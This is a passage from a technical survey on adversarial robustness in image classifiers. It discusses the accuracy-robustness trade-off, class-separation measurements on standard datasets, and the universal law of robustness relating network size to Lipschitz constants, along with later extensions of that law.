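Accuracy and robustness conflict when an encoder outputs two entries, the strong feature and the average of the weak ones. The attack can move either entry by 0.06. The decoder's margin is 1 if it uses the first entry but only about 0.03 if it uses the second. Accuracy above 95% requires the second entry, which the attack can move by more than the margin. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an idealised model in which the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features.

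Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are far enough apart to allow both. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes:

| Dataset | Twice the attack budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
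| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly accurate and keeps each image's label under any change smaller than r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27 brightness levels. This classifier's scores have a local Lipschitz constant of only 1/r, so the encoder and decoder together need not amplify small changes.

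The measurements by Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for the images they measured, but not that anyone could learn one that works on new images. The task by Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, because any two of 50,000 examples drawn from it would almost certainly be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞, and the test requires only 0.12. Yet the trade-off between accuracy and robustness would still be unavoidable for new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

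Their experiments point to the same difficulty. Adversarial training and two related methods made the scores smoothest, but performance was much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for some methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. The overfitted CIFAR-10 network in the previous section is a clear example of this difficulty.

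Measurements of learned representations support a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in current networks, but they do not show that it is permanent. Wang, Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost about five points of clean accuracy when it used only its robust features. However, the large vision transformer trained mostly on synthetic images is robust and still slightly more accurate on clean images than a standard ResNet-18. More data and a larger network can evidently recover much of the loss.

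### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why robust networks may need to be large. Suppose a function F with p parameters fits n training examples with d input values each. The labels contain noise of variance σ², and the mean squared training error is below σ² by at least a, so F has partly memorised the noise. Then, with high probability and apart from constants and logarithms,

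Lip(F) ≥ (a/σ) · √(nd/p)

where Lip(F) is the Lipschitz constant in ℓ2. The theorem requires parameters of reasonable size and a function that changes smoothly with them. It also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average:

Pr[ |F(x) − average| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²)

High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property with a moderate constant c.

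The proof, in outline, starts with random labels, +1 or −1. A smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so one chosen in advance fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times this. A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of N functions with log N about p, so it can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

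CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. Ignoring constant factors, and for inputs of typical length 1, a network with one parameter per image needs a Lipschitz constant of about 55. Lowering that constant to about 1 takes 150 million parameters. This lower bound is nearly tight, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits any labels on n well-separated points in d dimensions.

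For real data, Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. For MNIST, this predicts that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they assumed 14 million images. The usual thousand-class training set has about 1.3 million, which would lower the prediction to 1 to 10 billion. The billion-parameter model with 71.0% robust accuracy is at the bottom of that range, though it trained on far more images. Bubeck and Sellke describe these comparisons as highly speculative.

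The law applies to the classifier as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether the encoder or the decoder must amplify changes. It also concerns only the point where the classifier is steepest. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so a large Lipschitz constant need not mean a large S(x) at typical images.

### Extensions to classifiers and other data

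Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten changes the Lipschitz constant but no labels. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore divide the size of the score by its Lipschitz constant. For two classes with score s(x), suppose the training error is lower by a than the best true error possible in the family. Then, for p of at least n and apart from constants and logarithms,

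average of |s(x)| / Lip(s) ≤ (1/a) · √(p/nd)

This version is the most relevant to representations. With a linear decoder, |s(x)| is the decoder margin m(x) times the length of the weight vector, and Lip(s) is at most that length times the encoder's Lipschitz constant, Lip(g). The composed radius used for certificates, m(x)/Lip(g), is therefore at most |s(x)|/Lip(s), so its average has the same upper limit. For finite families of classifiers, the average distance from an image to the decision boundary itself is also limited.

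They trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. On CIFAR-10, both the average distance to the boundary and the normalised score rose with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the law but hardly tests it, since actual margins don't have to rise when their upper limit does. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only about 50% accurate on test images.

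Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), however large its weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this for ReLU and similar activations, up to a logarithmic factor. Each neuron creates a fold in the function, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L at a fold. This limits the weights that matter, even if the original weights are very large. Three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law.

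The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, but for arbitrary bounded data the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls from about √(nd/p) to √(n/p). *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies inputs whose distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and finds that the original rate holds as long as p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger networks the bound is weaker, and a Lipschitz constant near 1 may require only about n√d parameters instead of nd. On CIFAR-10, that is 55 parameters per image instead of 3,072. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also cites an extension to common classification losses.

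Network size is not sufficient for robustness either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues, who showed that, in their setting, random-features models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. These models consist of a fixed random encoder and a trained linear decoder. Some models that approximate training the whole network do reach the law's limit once p is about nd. Adding parameters therefore helps only if the encoder can use them.
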